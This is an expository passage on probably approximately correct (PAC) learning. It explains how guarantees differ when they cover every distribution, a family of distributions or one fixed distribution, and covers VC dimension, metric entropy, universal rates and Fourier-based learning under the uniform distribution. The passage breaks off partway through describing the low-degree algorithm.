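# Why the test distribution matters in PAC learning: guarantees for the uniform distribution, for product distributions and for every distribution

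## What does a PAC guarantee promise, and where does the distribution enter?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. Leslie Valiant introduced it in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and it became a foundation of computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn, from how much data and in how much time. In the model, an algorithm receives inputs with their correct labels and outputs a rule for labelling further inputs. A theorem in this field typically guarantees that the rule will, with high probability, have low error. Error is the share of inputs that the rule labels wrongly, with the inputs weighted by a probability distribution. The strength of a guarantee depends heavily on which distributions it covers.

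### Targets, examples and error

An input is usually an n-bit string in {0,1}^n, where each bit records whether an object has some attribute. The target is a function f that assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every input. Inputs labelled 1 are positive and the others are negative. The learner does not know f, but it does know that f belongs to the concept class C, the set of possible targets. Some such restriction is necessary. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that there would be nothing to learn if a fresh coin toss decided every label.

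Examples come from a distribution D over the inputs. Each time the learner asks for one, it receives an input x drawn independently from D, along with the label f(x). After m examples it outputs a hypothesis h, its own guess at the labelling rule. The error of h under D is the probability of disagreement with the target:

error_D(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

Two parameters set how good the result must be. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error allowed, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that the learner's hypothesis has error above ε. Kearns, Li and colleagues explain in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* why the model needs both, using a learner that must tell lions from other animals. Very small lions may exist but be so rare that none appears in the sample. The learner then wrongly concludes that every lion is large, and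 ε allows for the few mistakes that follow. By bad luck, every lion in the sample might also be able to walk on two legs. A hypothesis built on that sample may be wrong about most lions, and δ bounds the chance of such a sample.

To meet a PAC guarantee, a learner needs a number of examples, m(n, ε, δ), and time to run. The learner is efficient if both are polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and also in the size of the target when the class contains formulas of different sizes. Its hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise the learner could postpone the hard computation until the hypothesis is evaluated.

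In the standard model, the test inputs come from the same distribution D as the training examples. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, but may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. The PAC guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, and one of the oldest PAC algorithms shows how.

### A learner that works under any distribution

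Let C be the class of conjunctions (ANDs of literals), where a literal is a bit or its negation. The elimination algorithm starts with the AND of all 2n literals, which is 0 on every input because it includes both x₁ and its negation. For each positive example, the algorithm deletes every literal that is false on that example. It ignores negative examples and outputs the AND of the remaining literals.

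The target's own literals are true on every positive example, so they always survive. The hypothesis can therefore err in only one way, by answering 0 on a positive input because some superfluous literal is still there and is false on it. Call the probability, under D, of a positive input on which a given superfluous literal is false the weight of that literal. If every surviving superfluous literal has weight below ε/2n, the total error is below ε, because there are at most 2n of them. A literal with weight ε/2n or more survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/2n)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/2n). Adding this up over 2n literals gives a failure probability of at most δ once

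m ≥ (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ).

Kearns and colleagues state this bound. Servedio gives a smaller one, (1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln 1/δ), which comes from counting the 3^n possible conjunctions instead of single literals. With n = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first bound is about 1,200 examples and the second about 140.

The argument works for any distribution D, even an unknown one. Because the training and test examples both come from D, the training examples are likely to eliminate any literal that would cause many errors in the test.

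### Three guarantees

We say that an algorithm succeeds under D on target f if, for every ε and δ, it draws m(n, ε, δ) examples from D and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε under D. We can now define the three kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Statement | What the learner knows about D |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free | There are an algorithm and a bound m such that, for every D and every f in C, the algorithm succeeds under D on f. | Nothing |
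| Distribution-family | There are an algorithm and a bound m such that, for every D in a stated family and every f in C, the algorithm succeeds under D on f. | The family, but not which member it faces |
| Distribution-specific | For one fixed D, there are an algorithm and a bound m such that, for every f in C, the algorithm succeeds under D on f. | D itself |

The middle row follows the formal definition in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021). It includes the other two rows as extreme cases, since the family can contain every distribution or just one. Papers use these terms more loosely than the table does. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that "distribution-specific" can mean a learner that receives D as a hint and adapts to it, or a single algorithm that works across a range of distributions without adapting. In the table's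 terms, the second has a distribution-family guarantee.

The order of the clauses affects how strong the guarantee is. In the first row the algorithm and the bound come before D, so an adversary could inspect both and then pick the worst distribution. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, describe the distribution-free assumption this way, as an adversary's free choice of the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. If a distribution-specific guarantee is instead proved separately for each distribution, "for every D" comes before the algorithm and the bound. Both may then change with D, so the combined statement is much weaker than the guarantee in the first row.

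A guarantee is much weaker if the number of examples it requires may depend on D. For example, let the inputs be the positive integers and let C contain every possible labelling of them. Under any one D, some finite set of integers has almost all the probability, so a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and answers 0 elsewhere will reach error ε after some finite number of examples. But that number depends on D. If D is uniform over the first N integers, and N is far larger than m, then m examples reveal almost none of the labels, and on a randomly chosen labelling any learner errs on about half of the inputs. So no single number of examples is enough for every D. Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen (2025), in *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability*, study guarantees of this kind, where the number of examples may depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on the concept.

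### Uniform and product distributions

Most distribution-specific results concern two kinds of distribution on {0,1}^n. Under the uniform distribution, each of the 2^n inputs has probability 2^(−n). Under a product distribution, the bits are independent and each bit i is 1 with its own probability p_i, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its bits. The uniform distribution is the product distribution in which every p_i is 1/2.

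A product distribution takes only n numbers to describe, while an arbitrary distribution takes 2^n − 1, but a product distribution can't represent correlations between attributes. In the lion example of Kearns and colleagues, no lion is both wild and in a circus, and few lions walk on two legs although almost all circus lions do. No product distribution can have these correlations. For example, if some lions are wild and some live in circuses, independence implies a positive probability of a lion being both.

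The same hypothesis for the same target can have low error under one distribution and high error under another. Suppose the target is the AND of ten bits and the hypothesis answers 0 on every input. The hypothesis is wrong exactly when all ten bits are 1, so its error is the probability of that event under D. Under the uniform distribution, the error is 1/1024, about 0.001. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9, the error is 0.9^10, about 0.35. If D puts half of its probability on positive inputs, the error is 0.5, no better than guessing.

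The elimination algorithm meets the guarantee under all three distributions, though in different ways. Suppose the inputs consist of just these ten bits, so that the only positive input is the string of ten 1s, and the algorithm draws the 140 examples computed above for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Under the uniform distribution there is about an 87% chance that none of the 140 is positive. The algorithm then deletes nothing and outputs its initial contradiction, the always-0 hypothesis. It has learned almost nothing about the target, but its hypothesis is wrong only on the string of ten 1s, so its error is 1/1024, well below ε. Under the other two distributions a positive example is almost certain to appear, and a single one removes all ten negated literals and leaves exactly the target.

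Servedio observes that long ANDs hardly matter under the uniform distribution, because a uniformly random input satisfies an AND of t literals with probability only 2^(−t). Under an arbitrary distribution, however, even an AND whose length is proportional to n may be true most of the time. An algorithm designed only for the uniform distribution does not need to handle that case.

### Other terms and the main concept classes

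The guarantee so far assumes that some concept in C fits the labels perfectly, which is called the realizable setting. Agnostic learning drops this assumption. Examples are pairs (x, y) drawn from an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and labels, so the same input may appear with different labels. The learner must achieve error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best concept in C. If the best conjunction is wrong 8% of the time and ε is 0.01, an error of 9% is good enough. A distributional assumption in this setting restricts only the marginal distribution over inputs. For example, an agnostic learner for the uniform distribution can rely on the inputs being uniform, but it must work for any labels.

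A proper learner must output a hypothesis from C itself, while an improper learner may output any efficiently computable function. This freedom can make an otherwise infeasible learning problem feasible. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a target that is the OR of two conjunctions. Finding a good hypothesis of the same form is intractable, under the standard assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. A learner that may instead output an AND of two-literal ORs can succeed in polynomial time.

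Some learners can also make membership queries, in which they choose an input and receive its label. Servedio's examples are a teacher who answers questions and a scientific experiment designed by the learner. Learners may choose an input that D would never produce, so queries can give them information that no number of random examples contains. The error of the final hypothesis is still measured only on inputs drawn from D.

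Seven concept classes recur in the literature that compares these guarantees.

| Class | Functions it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | ANDs of literals | x₁ AND NOT x₄ |
| DNF formulas | ORs of conjunctions, known as terms; the size is the number of terms | (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃ AND x₅) |
| Decision trees | Branching sequences of tests on single bits, with an output at each leaf; the size is the number of leaves | If x₁ = 1, output x₂; otherwise output x₃ |
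| k-juntas | Functions that depend on at most k of the n bits | The majority vote of x₂, x₅ and x₉ (k = 3) |
| Parities | Functions that report whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s | x₁ + x₃ + x₄ is odd |
| Halfspaces, or linear threshold functions | Functions that are 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold | 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 |
| Constant-depth circuits | Networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and any number of wires into a gate | An AND of several DNF formulas |

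Several of these classes contain others. A conjunction is a DNF formula with one term. It is also a halfspace, because the AND of ten bits is 1 when their sum is at least 10. Every k-junta has a decision tree with at most 2^k leaves. A tree with s leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most s terms, one for each leaf that outputs 1, and a DNF formula is a circuit of depth two. An improper learner for DNF formulas therefore also learns decision trees of comparable size. Learning DNF formulas is the more ambitious goal, because the unknown target may be any of a wider range of functions.

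### Why every distribution, and why only one

The model in Valiant's paper differs from what is now called PAC learning. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) explain that Valiant's learner saw only positive examples, could make membership queries, and had to output a hypothesis with no false positives. But Valiant's model already required the learner to succeed under every distribution. He took the examples to have a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and he did not assume that the attributes were independent, writing that they could "be functions of each other".

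His reason, given in the paper's closing remarks, is that teacher and learner need to agree only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs. How their rules behave on unnatural inputs is irrelevant, so a concept can be defined without describing all possible worlds. But the designer of a general-purpose learner does not know beforehand which natural inputs it will receive, or how often, so a guarantee that assumed a particular distribution might not apply where the learner is used. Kearns and colleagues raise the same problem with earlier work in statistical pattern recognition, whose assumed distributions were "not necessarily representative of nature".

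Even so, one theorem in the 1984 paper does restrict D, though only mildly. In Valiant's model, inputs can leave some bits undetermined, and his result for general DNF formulas holds only for distributions that never produce such incomplete inputs. The theorem places no limit on the probabilities of complete inputs.

In 1987, Michael Kearns, Ming Li, Leonard Pitt and Valiant proposed fixing the distribution. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, credit them with being the first to consider this setting, as a way around the computational hardness of distribution-free learning. In their survey of Boolean concept learning, the four explain that each of the hardness proofs they had at that point constructs one particular distribution on which no efficient algorithm of the required kind can succeed. This rules out a distribution-free guarantee,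 but the same class might still be learnable under distributions that one would expect to meet. Where a class was intractable or its status unknown, they thought it reasonable to look for algorithms that work under specific natural distributions.

Their first evidence concerned read-once DNF formulas, in which each variable appears at most once. In the distribution-free model, this restriction makes the problem no easier. An ordinary DNF formula can be turned into a read-once one by giving the learner several copies of every bit and letting each occurrence of a variable use a different copy. A distribution-free learner must handle these inputs even though copies of the same bit are perfectly correlated. Under the uniform distribution all bits are independent, so the reduction fails. For that distribution, the four researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm for read-once DNF formulas.

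Servedio concedes that a strong assumption about D arguably goes against the spirit of the original model. Blanc and colleagues call the assumption that the bits are independent "strong and stylized", since much of the complexity of real data lies in correlations.

The statistical side of the question, which ignores computing time, developed separately. Kulkarni (1989) reports that Benedek and Itai had characterised the classes learnable under one fixed distribution and stated a conjecture about classes of distributions. A characterisation in terms of the VC dimension already existed for the distribution-free case. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way.

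## How many examples does each kind of guarantee need?

If a learner has unlimited computing time, it can compare every concept in C with its data, and only the number of examples limits what it can learn. The number needed for the distribution-free guarantee depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class. For one fixed distribution, it depends on how far apart the concepts are under that distribution. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the families of distributions in between, and several natural candidates have failed.

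### Every distribution

A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can label those inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, conjunctions over 100 bits shatter the 100 strings that contain exactly one 0. For any subset of these strings, the AND of the bits where they have their 0s labels the subset 0 and the other strings 1. The VC dimension of this class is therefore at least 100.

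Under some technical conditions, three properties of a class are equivalent: its VC dimension is finite, it satisfies uniform convergence, and some learner meets the distribution-free guarantee for it. Hopkins and colleagues call this the Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, credits Blumer and colleagues with linking VC dimension to learnability.

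Uniform convergence means that, with enough examples, the error of every concept in the class on the sample is simultaneously close to its true error. In the distribution-free setting, the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution. Any concept that fits the sample well is then a good hypothesis, so the learner can use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs a concept that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

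Finite VC dimension leads to uniform convergence because it limits how many labellings the class can produce. There are 2^m possible labellings of m inputs, but the number that a class of VC dimension d produces grows only like m^d. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, the class produces fewer than 3 × 10^23 labellings out of about 10^301. Suppose we draw a second sample of m examples. A concept with error above ε that fits the first sample perfectly will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. Since both samples come from the same source, we can treat them as a random split of one pooled sample of 2m examples. The chance that a random split puts k mistakes all in the second half is at most 2^(−k). Adding this up over all the labellings that the class produces on the pooled sample gives at most a polynomial in m times 2^(−εm/2), which tends to zero as m grows. The distribution D does not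 appear in this calculation, so the bound holds for every D.

The argument gives a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), this is tight for ERM in general, since there are classes and distributions on which some ERM learners need that many examples. Nor can proper learners in general reach the best possible bound, as *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes. An improper learner can. Steve Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, removed the factor ln(1/ε) and reached

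m of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

which no learner can improve by more than a constant factor. A very simple method turns out to be enough. The learner splits its sample into three equal blocks, fits a consistent concept to each and takes a majority vote. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves that this attains the optimal bound, which confirms a conjecture from the 2024 paper.

In the agnostic setting, the optimal sample size is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the excess over the best concept's error. Halving ε takes four times as many examples, instead of twice as many as in the realizable setting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) explains that plain ERM achieves this order, with no extra logarithmic factor.

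### The distribution an adversary would choose

The lower bound comes from a distribution under which most examples are useless to the learner. For conjunctions over 100 bits, such a distribution D gives probability 0.96 to the string of 100 ones and 0.0004 to each of the 100 strings with exactly one 0, for a total of 0.04 on these rare strings. The adversary tosses a fair coin to label each rare string. Because the class shatters the rare strings, for each outcome of the tosses some conjunction of unnegated bits fits all the labels, and it always labels the string of ones 1.

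The learner can only guess the label of a rare string that it has not seen, and half of its guesses will be wrong. A given rare string is missing from m examples with probability (1 − 0.0004)^m. The expected error is therefore at least

½ × 0.04 × (1 − 0.0004)^m.

This is 0.02 before the first example and falls to 0.01 only when m reaches about 1,730. On average, 69 of those examples are rare strings, and the others repeat a label the learner already has. For comparison, Servedio's counting bound for conjunctions, which holds under any distribution, guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence from about 11,300 examples.

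For a general d and ε, the adversary gives the rare inputs a total probability of 4ε, and the learner needs about 0.17d/ε examples to bring its expected error down to ε. A lower bound on expected error also limits PAC guarantees. In the example, the error never exceeds 0.04 if the learner labels the string of ones correctly. If the average error is above 0.01, the error must exceed 0.005 with probability at least 1/7, so the learner can't guarantee an error of at most 0.005 with δ below 1/7. The other term in the bound, ln(1/δ)/ε, comes from a single input with probability slightly above ε, which may not appear in the sample. If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can make d arbitrarily large while keeping ε fixed, so no finite number of examples is enough.

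Knowing D would not help the learner, because even the exact probabilities of all 101 strings give no information about the labels of unseen strings. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) makes this point about the classical lower bound in general. A distribution-specific guarantee therefore needs fewer examples only if the distribution makes learning easier. If the same 101 strings are equally likely, about 390 examples bring the expected error down to 0.01.

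Hopkins and colleagues call the distributions in such lower bounds "contrived", and the example shows why. The adversary has to find a large shattered set, spread a small probability evenly over it, put nearly all the rest on one uninformative input, and adjust the proportions to the learner's target accuracy. The labels of the rare inputs must also have no pattern. Real data might have some of these features, but there is little reason to expect all of them together.

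### One known distribution

When D is fixed, the distance between two concepts f and g, written dist_D(f, g), is the error of f measured against g. An ε-cover is a set of hypotheses such that every concept in C is within distance ε of at least one of them. If the smallest ε-cover has N(ε) hypotheses, then log₂ N(ε) is the metric entropy of the class under D. Benedek and Itai proved in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991) that a class is learnable under D if and only if it has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0.

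To see that finite covers are enough, let the learner use its knowledge of D to build an ε/2-cover before it sees any data. One hypothesis in this cover has error at most ε/2. The learner draws its examples and outputs the member of the cover that disagrees with the fewest labels. It fails only if some member with error above ε looks at least as good as the one with error at most ε/2. For each bad member, the probability of this shrinks exponentially with εm. Because the cover is finite, adding up these probabilities gives a usable bound, and in Kulkarni's statement of the theorem

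m = (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ)

examples suffice. The class may be infinite, but the learner has to choose among only finitely many hypotheses.

For the converse, suppose that C contains M concepts that are all more than 2ε apart. Any fixed sample of m inputs can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so the learner can output at most 2^m hypotheses. Each hypothesis is within ε of at most one of the M concepts, so the learner succeeds on at most 2^m of them. A success probability of 1 − δ therefore requires m ≥ log₂((1 − δ)M). If no further concept can be added to the collection, every concept in C lies within 2ε of one of the M concepts, so these concepts form a 2ε-cover and M is at least N(2ε). If there is no finite 2ε-cover, M can be arbitrarily large, so no m is enough.

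Conjunctions can be learned from far fewer examples when the distribution is favourable. Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction of five or more literals is true with probability at most 1/32, so it lies within 0.05 of the hypothesis that always outputs 0. That hypothesis and all conjunctions of at most four literals therefore form a 0.05-cover. With a million bits, the cover has about 7 × 10^23 members, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of this number and gives about 18,500 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The adversary's distribution on a million bits would require about 1.7 million examples just to bring the expected error down to 0.1. The sample size for conjunctions grows with log n under the uniform distribution and with n in the distribution-free setting.

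The gap can also be infinite. In a simple example from Kulkarni, the inputs are the real numbers between 0 and 1, D is uniform, and each concept is the set of inputs that it labels 1. The class C contains the whole interval and every finite set of points. It shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. Uniform convergence fails too. If the target is the whole interval, then for any sample, however large, the set of sampled points fits all the labels, so its measured error is 0 even though its true error is 1. An ERM learner might output such a set every time.

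Yet one example is enough to learn this class under the uniform distribution. A finite set has probability zero, so all finite sets are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from the whole interval. The interval and any finite set, such as {0}, therefore form a cover of size two. The learner outputs the interval if the example has label 1 and {0} otherwise, and its error is 0 with probability 1.

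A similar class on strings of 40 bits contains every set of at most 2^20 strings, together with the set of all strings. Its VC dimension is over a million, but each of the smaller sets has probability at most 2^(−20) under the uniform distribution. A learner can therefore distinguish the full set from the smaller ones using the label of a single random string, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error.

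Learning under one distribution is thus possible without uniform convergence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the condition for uniform convergence in 1971, and *Polynomial Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies to Probabilities*, by Bertoni, Campadelli and colleagues, describes it. The condition depends on how many labellings the class produces on m inputs drawn from D. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the base-2 logarithm of this number, averaged over samples and divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. In Kulkarni's example, m random points are almost certainly distinct and the class produces all 2^m labellings, so the ratio stays at 1.

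Some classes cannot be learned even under the uniform distribution on the interval. Kulkarni's example is the class of all Borel sets, which includes practically every set one could describe. For each k, it contains the set of numbers whose kth binary digit is 1. Any two of these infinitely many sets disagree on exactly half of the interval, so the class has no finite cover at distance 1/4, and no number of examples is enough to learn it.

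### Families of distributions

As *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) points out, Benedek and Itai construct a separate algorithm for each distribution D. A guarantee for a family of distributions requires a single algorithm that works without being given D, which determines the cover to use.

Benedek and Itai conjectured that, despite this ignorance, a class is learnable over a family of distributions if and only if, for every ε, one finite number bounds N(ε) under all distributions in the family. The counting argument above shows that such a bound is necessary. It is also sufficient in the two extreme cases. For a single distribution, this follows from the theorem just proved, and for the family of all distributions, the condition is equivalent to finite VC dimension.

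Kulkarni confirmed the conjecture for several other families, including all mixtures of a finite number of distributions. He also considered a family that contains every distribution of the form (1 − λ)D₀ + λP, where D₀ is fixed, λ is a small positive number and P is arbitrary. Nearly all examples come from a known source, but an adversary controls a fraction λ of them. A class is learnable over this family only if its VC dimension is finite, just as if the adversary controlled all the examples. This is because a hypothesis with error at most λε under the mixture has error at most ε under P. If λ is 0.001, the adversary matters only when the required error is below roughly 0.001, but a PAC learner must be able to reach any positive error.

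But the conjecture is false in general. *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* (Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2010; first published in 1994) refuted it with a counterexample. Hopkins and colleagues give a similar one. Inputs are infinite sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and concept f_i labels a sequence 1 when its ith symbol is 0. Under distribution D_i, the ith symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For every other j, the jth symbol is usually 2, but it is 0 with a small probability p_j and 1 with the same probability, where p_j decreases very slowly as j grows. Under any one D_i, almost all concepts are nearly always 0, so there is a small cover, and the same bound on its size holds for every i.

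But the learner doesn't know i. When the target is f_i and the distribution is D_i, the learner has to find the position whose symbol is 0 in every positive example and 1 in every negative one. Another position j shows the same pattern by chance with probability p_j^m. This probability is tiny, but p_j decreases so slowly that the sum of p_j^m over all j is infinite for every m. So some other position will probably fit just as well, however many examples the learner has. If the adversary chooses i suitably, the learner has no reason to prefer the true position to a false one, and a wrong choice means a large error.

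No single number can replace metric entropy and do for distribution families what the VC dimension does in the distribution-free case, as Lechner and Ben-David (2024) proved in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*. Their construction allows every labelling and uses distributions that put probability 1 − γ on one input and spread the remaining γ uniformly over a subset of n others. Reaching error γ/8 takes a number of examples proportional to n. Combining infinitely many such groups of distributions, with γ shrinking towards 0 and n growing, gives a family that is still learnable, because for any given ε only finitely many groups have a γ large enough to matter. But n can grow arbitrarily fast. One such family needs more than 2^k examples to reach error 1/k, which for an error of 0.01 is over 10^30, and other families need far more.

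This rules out a dimension with whole-number values. Such a dimension would give one bound on the sample size for each value, and so a list of bounds g₁, g₂, g₃, …, each a function of k. But some learnable family needs at least max(g₁(k), …, g_k(k)) + 1 examples at each k, which eventually exceeds every bound on the list. This problem does not arise in the distribution-free setting, because the sample size always grows roughly like d/ε. Lechner and Ben-David leave open a scale-sensitive characterisation, with a separate condition for each ε. Benedek and Itai's conjecture was of this type, so its failure does not follow from the newer theorem. Neither that theorem nor the conjecture's failure excludes a better condition of the same type.

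Hopkins and colleagues took another approach and asked how much a successful learner must know about D. The final version of their paper, published in 2025, compares learning with density estimation, which here means estimating the distances dist_D(f, g) between concepts from unlabelled examples. They define two versions of density estimation, both of which allow the estimates to be wrong for some concepts. Both require a set G of concepts whose distances from one another are all estimated accurately, and any given concept must belong to G with high probability. The learner knows G in intermediate density estimation, but need not know which concepts it contains in weak density estimation.

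For families that meet Benedek and Itai's condition, intermediate density estimation is enough for learning. The learner finds a distribution in the family that matches its estimates on G, builds a cover as if that distribution were D, and uses labelled examples to choose from the cover. Weak density estimation is necessary for learning. Running a learner on every labelling that the class gives to an unlabelled sample yields a finite set of hypotheses. For any given concept, this set contains a good approximation with high probability, and distances between hypotheses in the set are easy to estimate.

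Neither implication can be reversed, so learnability lies strictly between weak and intermediate density estimation, which differ only in whether the learner must identify which of its estimates are reliable. The sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s allow weak density estimation, because a short sample is enough to identify the special position among any few given positions, yet the class is not learnable. Hopkins and colleagues show that a learner can succeed without intermediate density estimation, using a hidden string of n bits. Each input is a copy of this string in which every bit has been flipped independently with a small probability ρ, and each concept returns one bit of the input. Each concept is almost constant, so a learner that always predicts the majority label has error ρ after a few examples, however large n is. Intermediate density estimation would require the learner to identify with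 confidence which of about half the bits agree with one another. If n is large, some bits will have flipped in every example so far, and the learner cannot distinguish them from bits that never flipped. The number of examples must therefore grow with log n.

A learner that is not told D can do much worse than one that is. Dughmi and Pour recount a result of Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, who found a class and a family of distributions for which informed learners quickly reach low error under every member. For any sample size, an uninformed learner does little better than random guessing on some member. Dughmi and Pour trace such failures to distributions that look alike in unlabelled data but require different learners. They therefore compare the uninformed learner only with error bounds that an informed learner could certify from unlabelled data. In the distribution-free setting, one algorithm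 can match all such bounds, up to a constant factor in the error, if it has roughly the square of the number of examples the informed learner uses. They also prove that this increase is close to unavoidable. For restricted families of distributions, even matching these certifiable bounds can be impossible.

These negative results concern arbitrary families of distributions, and learning over a particular family can be much easier. For example, some classes with a huge VC dimension are learnable over all distributions that an efficient algorithm can sample.

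### Bounds that may depend on the distribution

The worst distribution changes with the sample size. If the adversary's distribution from above stays the same, with a total probability of 0.04 on the rare strings, and the learner collects 10,000 examples, its expected error falls to about 0.0004. An adversary who knew the sample size would have given the rare strings a total probability of only 0.01, raising the expected error to about 0.0018. The distribution-free bound applies when the adversary can choose a new distribution for each sample size. If the data came from one fixed distribution, the learner's error would fall exponentially as the sample grew.

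Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore studied guarantees in which one algorithm must work for every distribution, but the constants may depend on the distribution. A class is universally learnable at rate R if there is an algorithm such that, for every distribution D and every target in the class, there are positive constants A and c with

expected error after m examples ≤ A × R(cm).

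"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, apart from some trivial classes, only three optimal rates are possible in the realizable setting: exponential, 1/m, and arbitrarily slow. An arbitrarily slow rate means that the error tends to zero under every distribution, but no single rate holds for all of them. The VC dimension does not determine which rate applies.

| Class | VC dimension | Worst-case error | Universal rate |
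|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the positive integers (1 when x ≥ t) | 1 | of order 1/m | Exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | of order 1/m | 1/m |
| Inputs in separate blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3, …; each concept is a subset of one block | Infinite | Does not tend to zero | Exponential |
| All measurable functions on the real line | Infinite | Does not tend to zero | Arbitrarily slow |

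The class of blocks has infinite VC dimension but can be learned at an exponential rate. The learner answers 0 until it sees a positive example, which reveals the block containing the target and leaves only finitely many concepts. Under a fixed distribution, the chance of having seen no positive example falls exponentially with the sample size m, and so does the chance that a wrong concept from the block survives. But an adversary who knows m can choose a block much larger than m, so no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

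Bousquet and colleagues characterise the three cases with infinite trees. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input, the two branches below it are its possible labels, and every finite path from the top must agree with some concept. A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. Thresholds on the real line have one, since the learner can halve an interval forever. Thresholds on the integers do not, because after one label of 1 at x only the thresholds up to x remain. Whether the rate is 1/m or arbitrarily slow depends on a similar tree, whose nodes hold sets of inputs that grow with depth.

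A universal rate is less useful for choosing a sample size, because the learner does not know the constants. For the class of blocks, no sample size chosen in advance guarantees an error below, say, 0.1, even though the error eventually falls exponentially. The theory also does not distinguish between classes on {0,1}^n, because for any given n these classes are finite, and every finite class has an exponential rate, or a better one in trivial cases. The rates for conjunctions and for the class of all Boolean functions therefore differ only in their constants.

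*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the classification to agnostic learning, where the rate describes how fast the learner's excess error over the best concept shrinks. Nontrivial finite classes still have an exponential rate. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have a rate slightly slower than exponential. For classes whose realizable rate was 1/m, the excess error falls faster than 1/√m, but no specific faster rate holds for every distribution. The classes with arbitrarily slow rates are the same as in the realizable case.

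## Why does the uniform distribution make fast algorithms possible?

The sample sizes above are for a learner that can compare every concept in the class with its data, which may take exponential time. Under the uniform distribution, a learner can often avoid this search by treating the target as a weighted sum of parities. It estimates each weight with an average over random examples and predicts with the resulting sum. This is fast when a small, known set of parities accounts for most of the target.

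### Functions as sums of parities

The algebra is simpler if bits and labels take the values 1 and −1, with 1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1. The parity of a set S of bits is then just their product, written χ_S(x), and the parity of the empty set is the constant 1. There are 2^n parities on n bits. Every function f on {−1,1}^n has exactly one expression of the form

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x).

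The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f, and the degree of a term is the number of bits in S. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three bits are 1, the sum is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If x₃ changes to −1, the last two terms cancel and the sum is still 1.

Under the uniform distribution, the parities are orthonormal, meaning that the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions (2021) gives the short proof. Any bit in both sets appears squared in the product, and its square is 1, so only the bits in exactly one of the sets remain. Because the bits are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Each bit is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so each average is 0, and so their product is 0 whenever S and T differ.

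Two facts follow. If we multiply the expansion of f by χ_S and take the average, every term except one vanishes, which leaves

f̂(S) = E[f(x)χ_S(x)].

The product f(x)χ_S(x) is 1 where f agrees with the parity and −1 where it disagrees, so the coefficient is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs, which gives 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on two, which gives 2/8 − 6/8 = −½. A learner can estimate any coefficient by averaging this product over random examples.

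The other fact is Parseval's theorem. Squaring the expansion and averaging removes the cross terms, so the squared coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 when f takes values ±1. The weight of f on a set is the square of that set's coefficient. Majority has total weight 0.75 at degree 1 and 0.25 at degree 3.

### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, built a learner from these facts. It needs only random examples:

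1. Choose a degree k and draw m examples.
2. For every set S of at most k bits, compute the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over the examples. Call it a_S.
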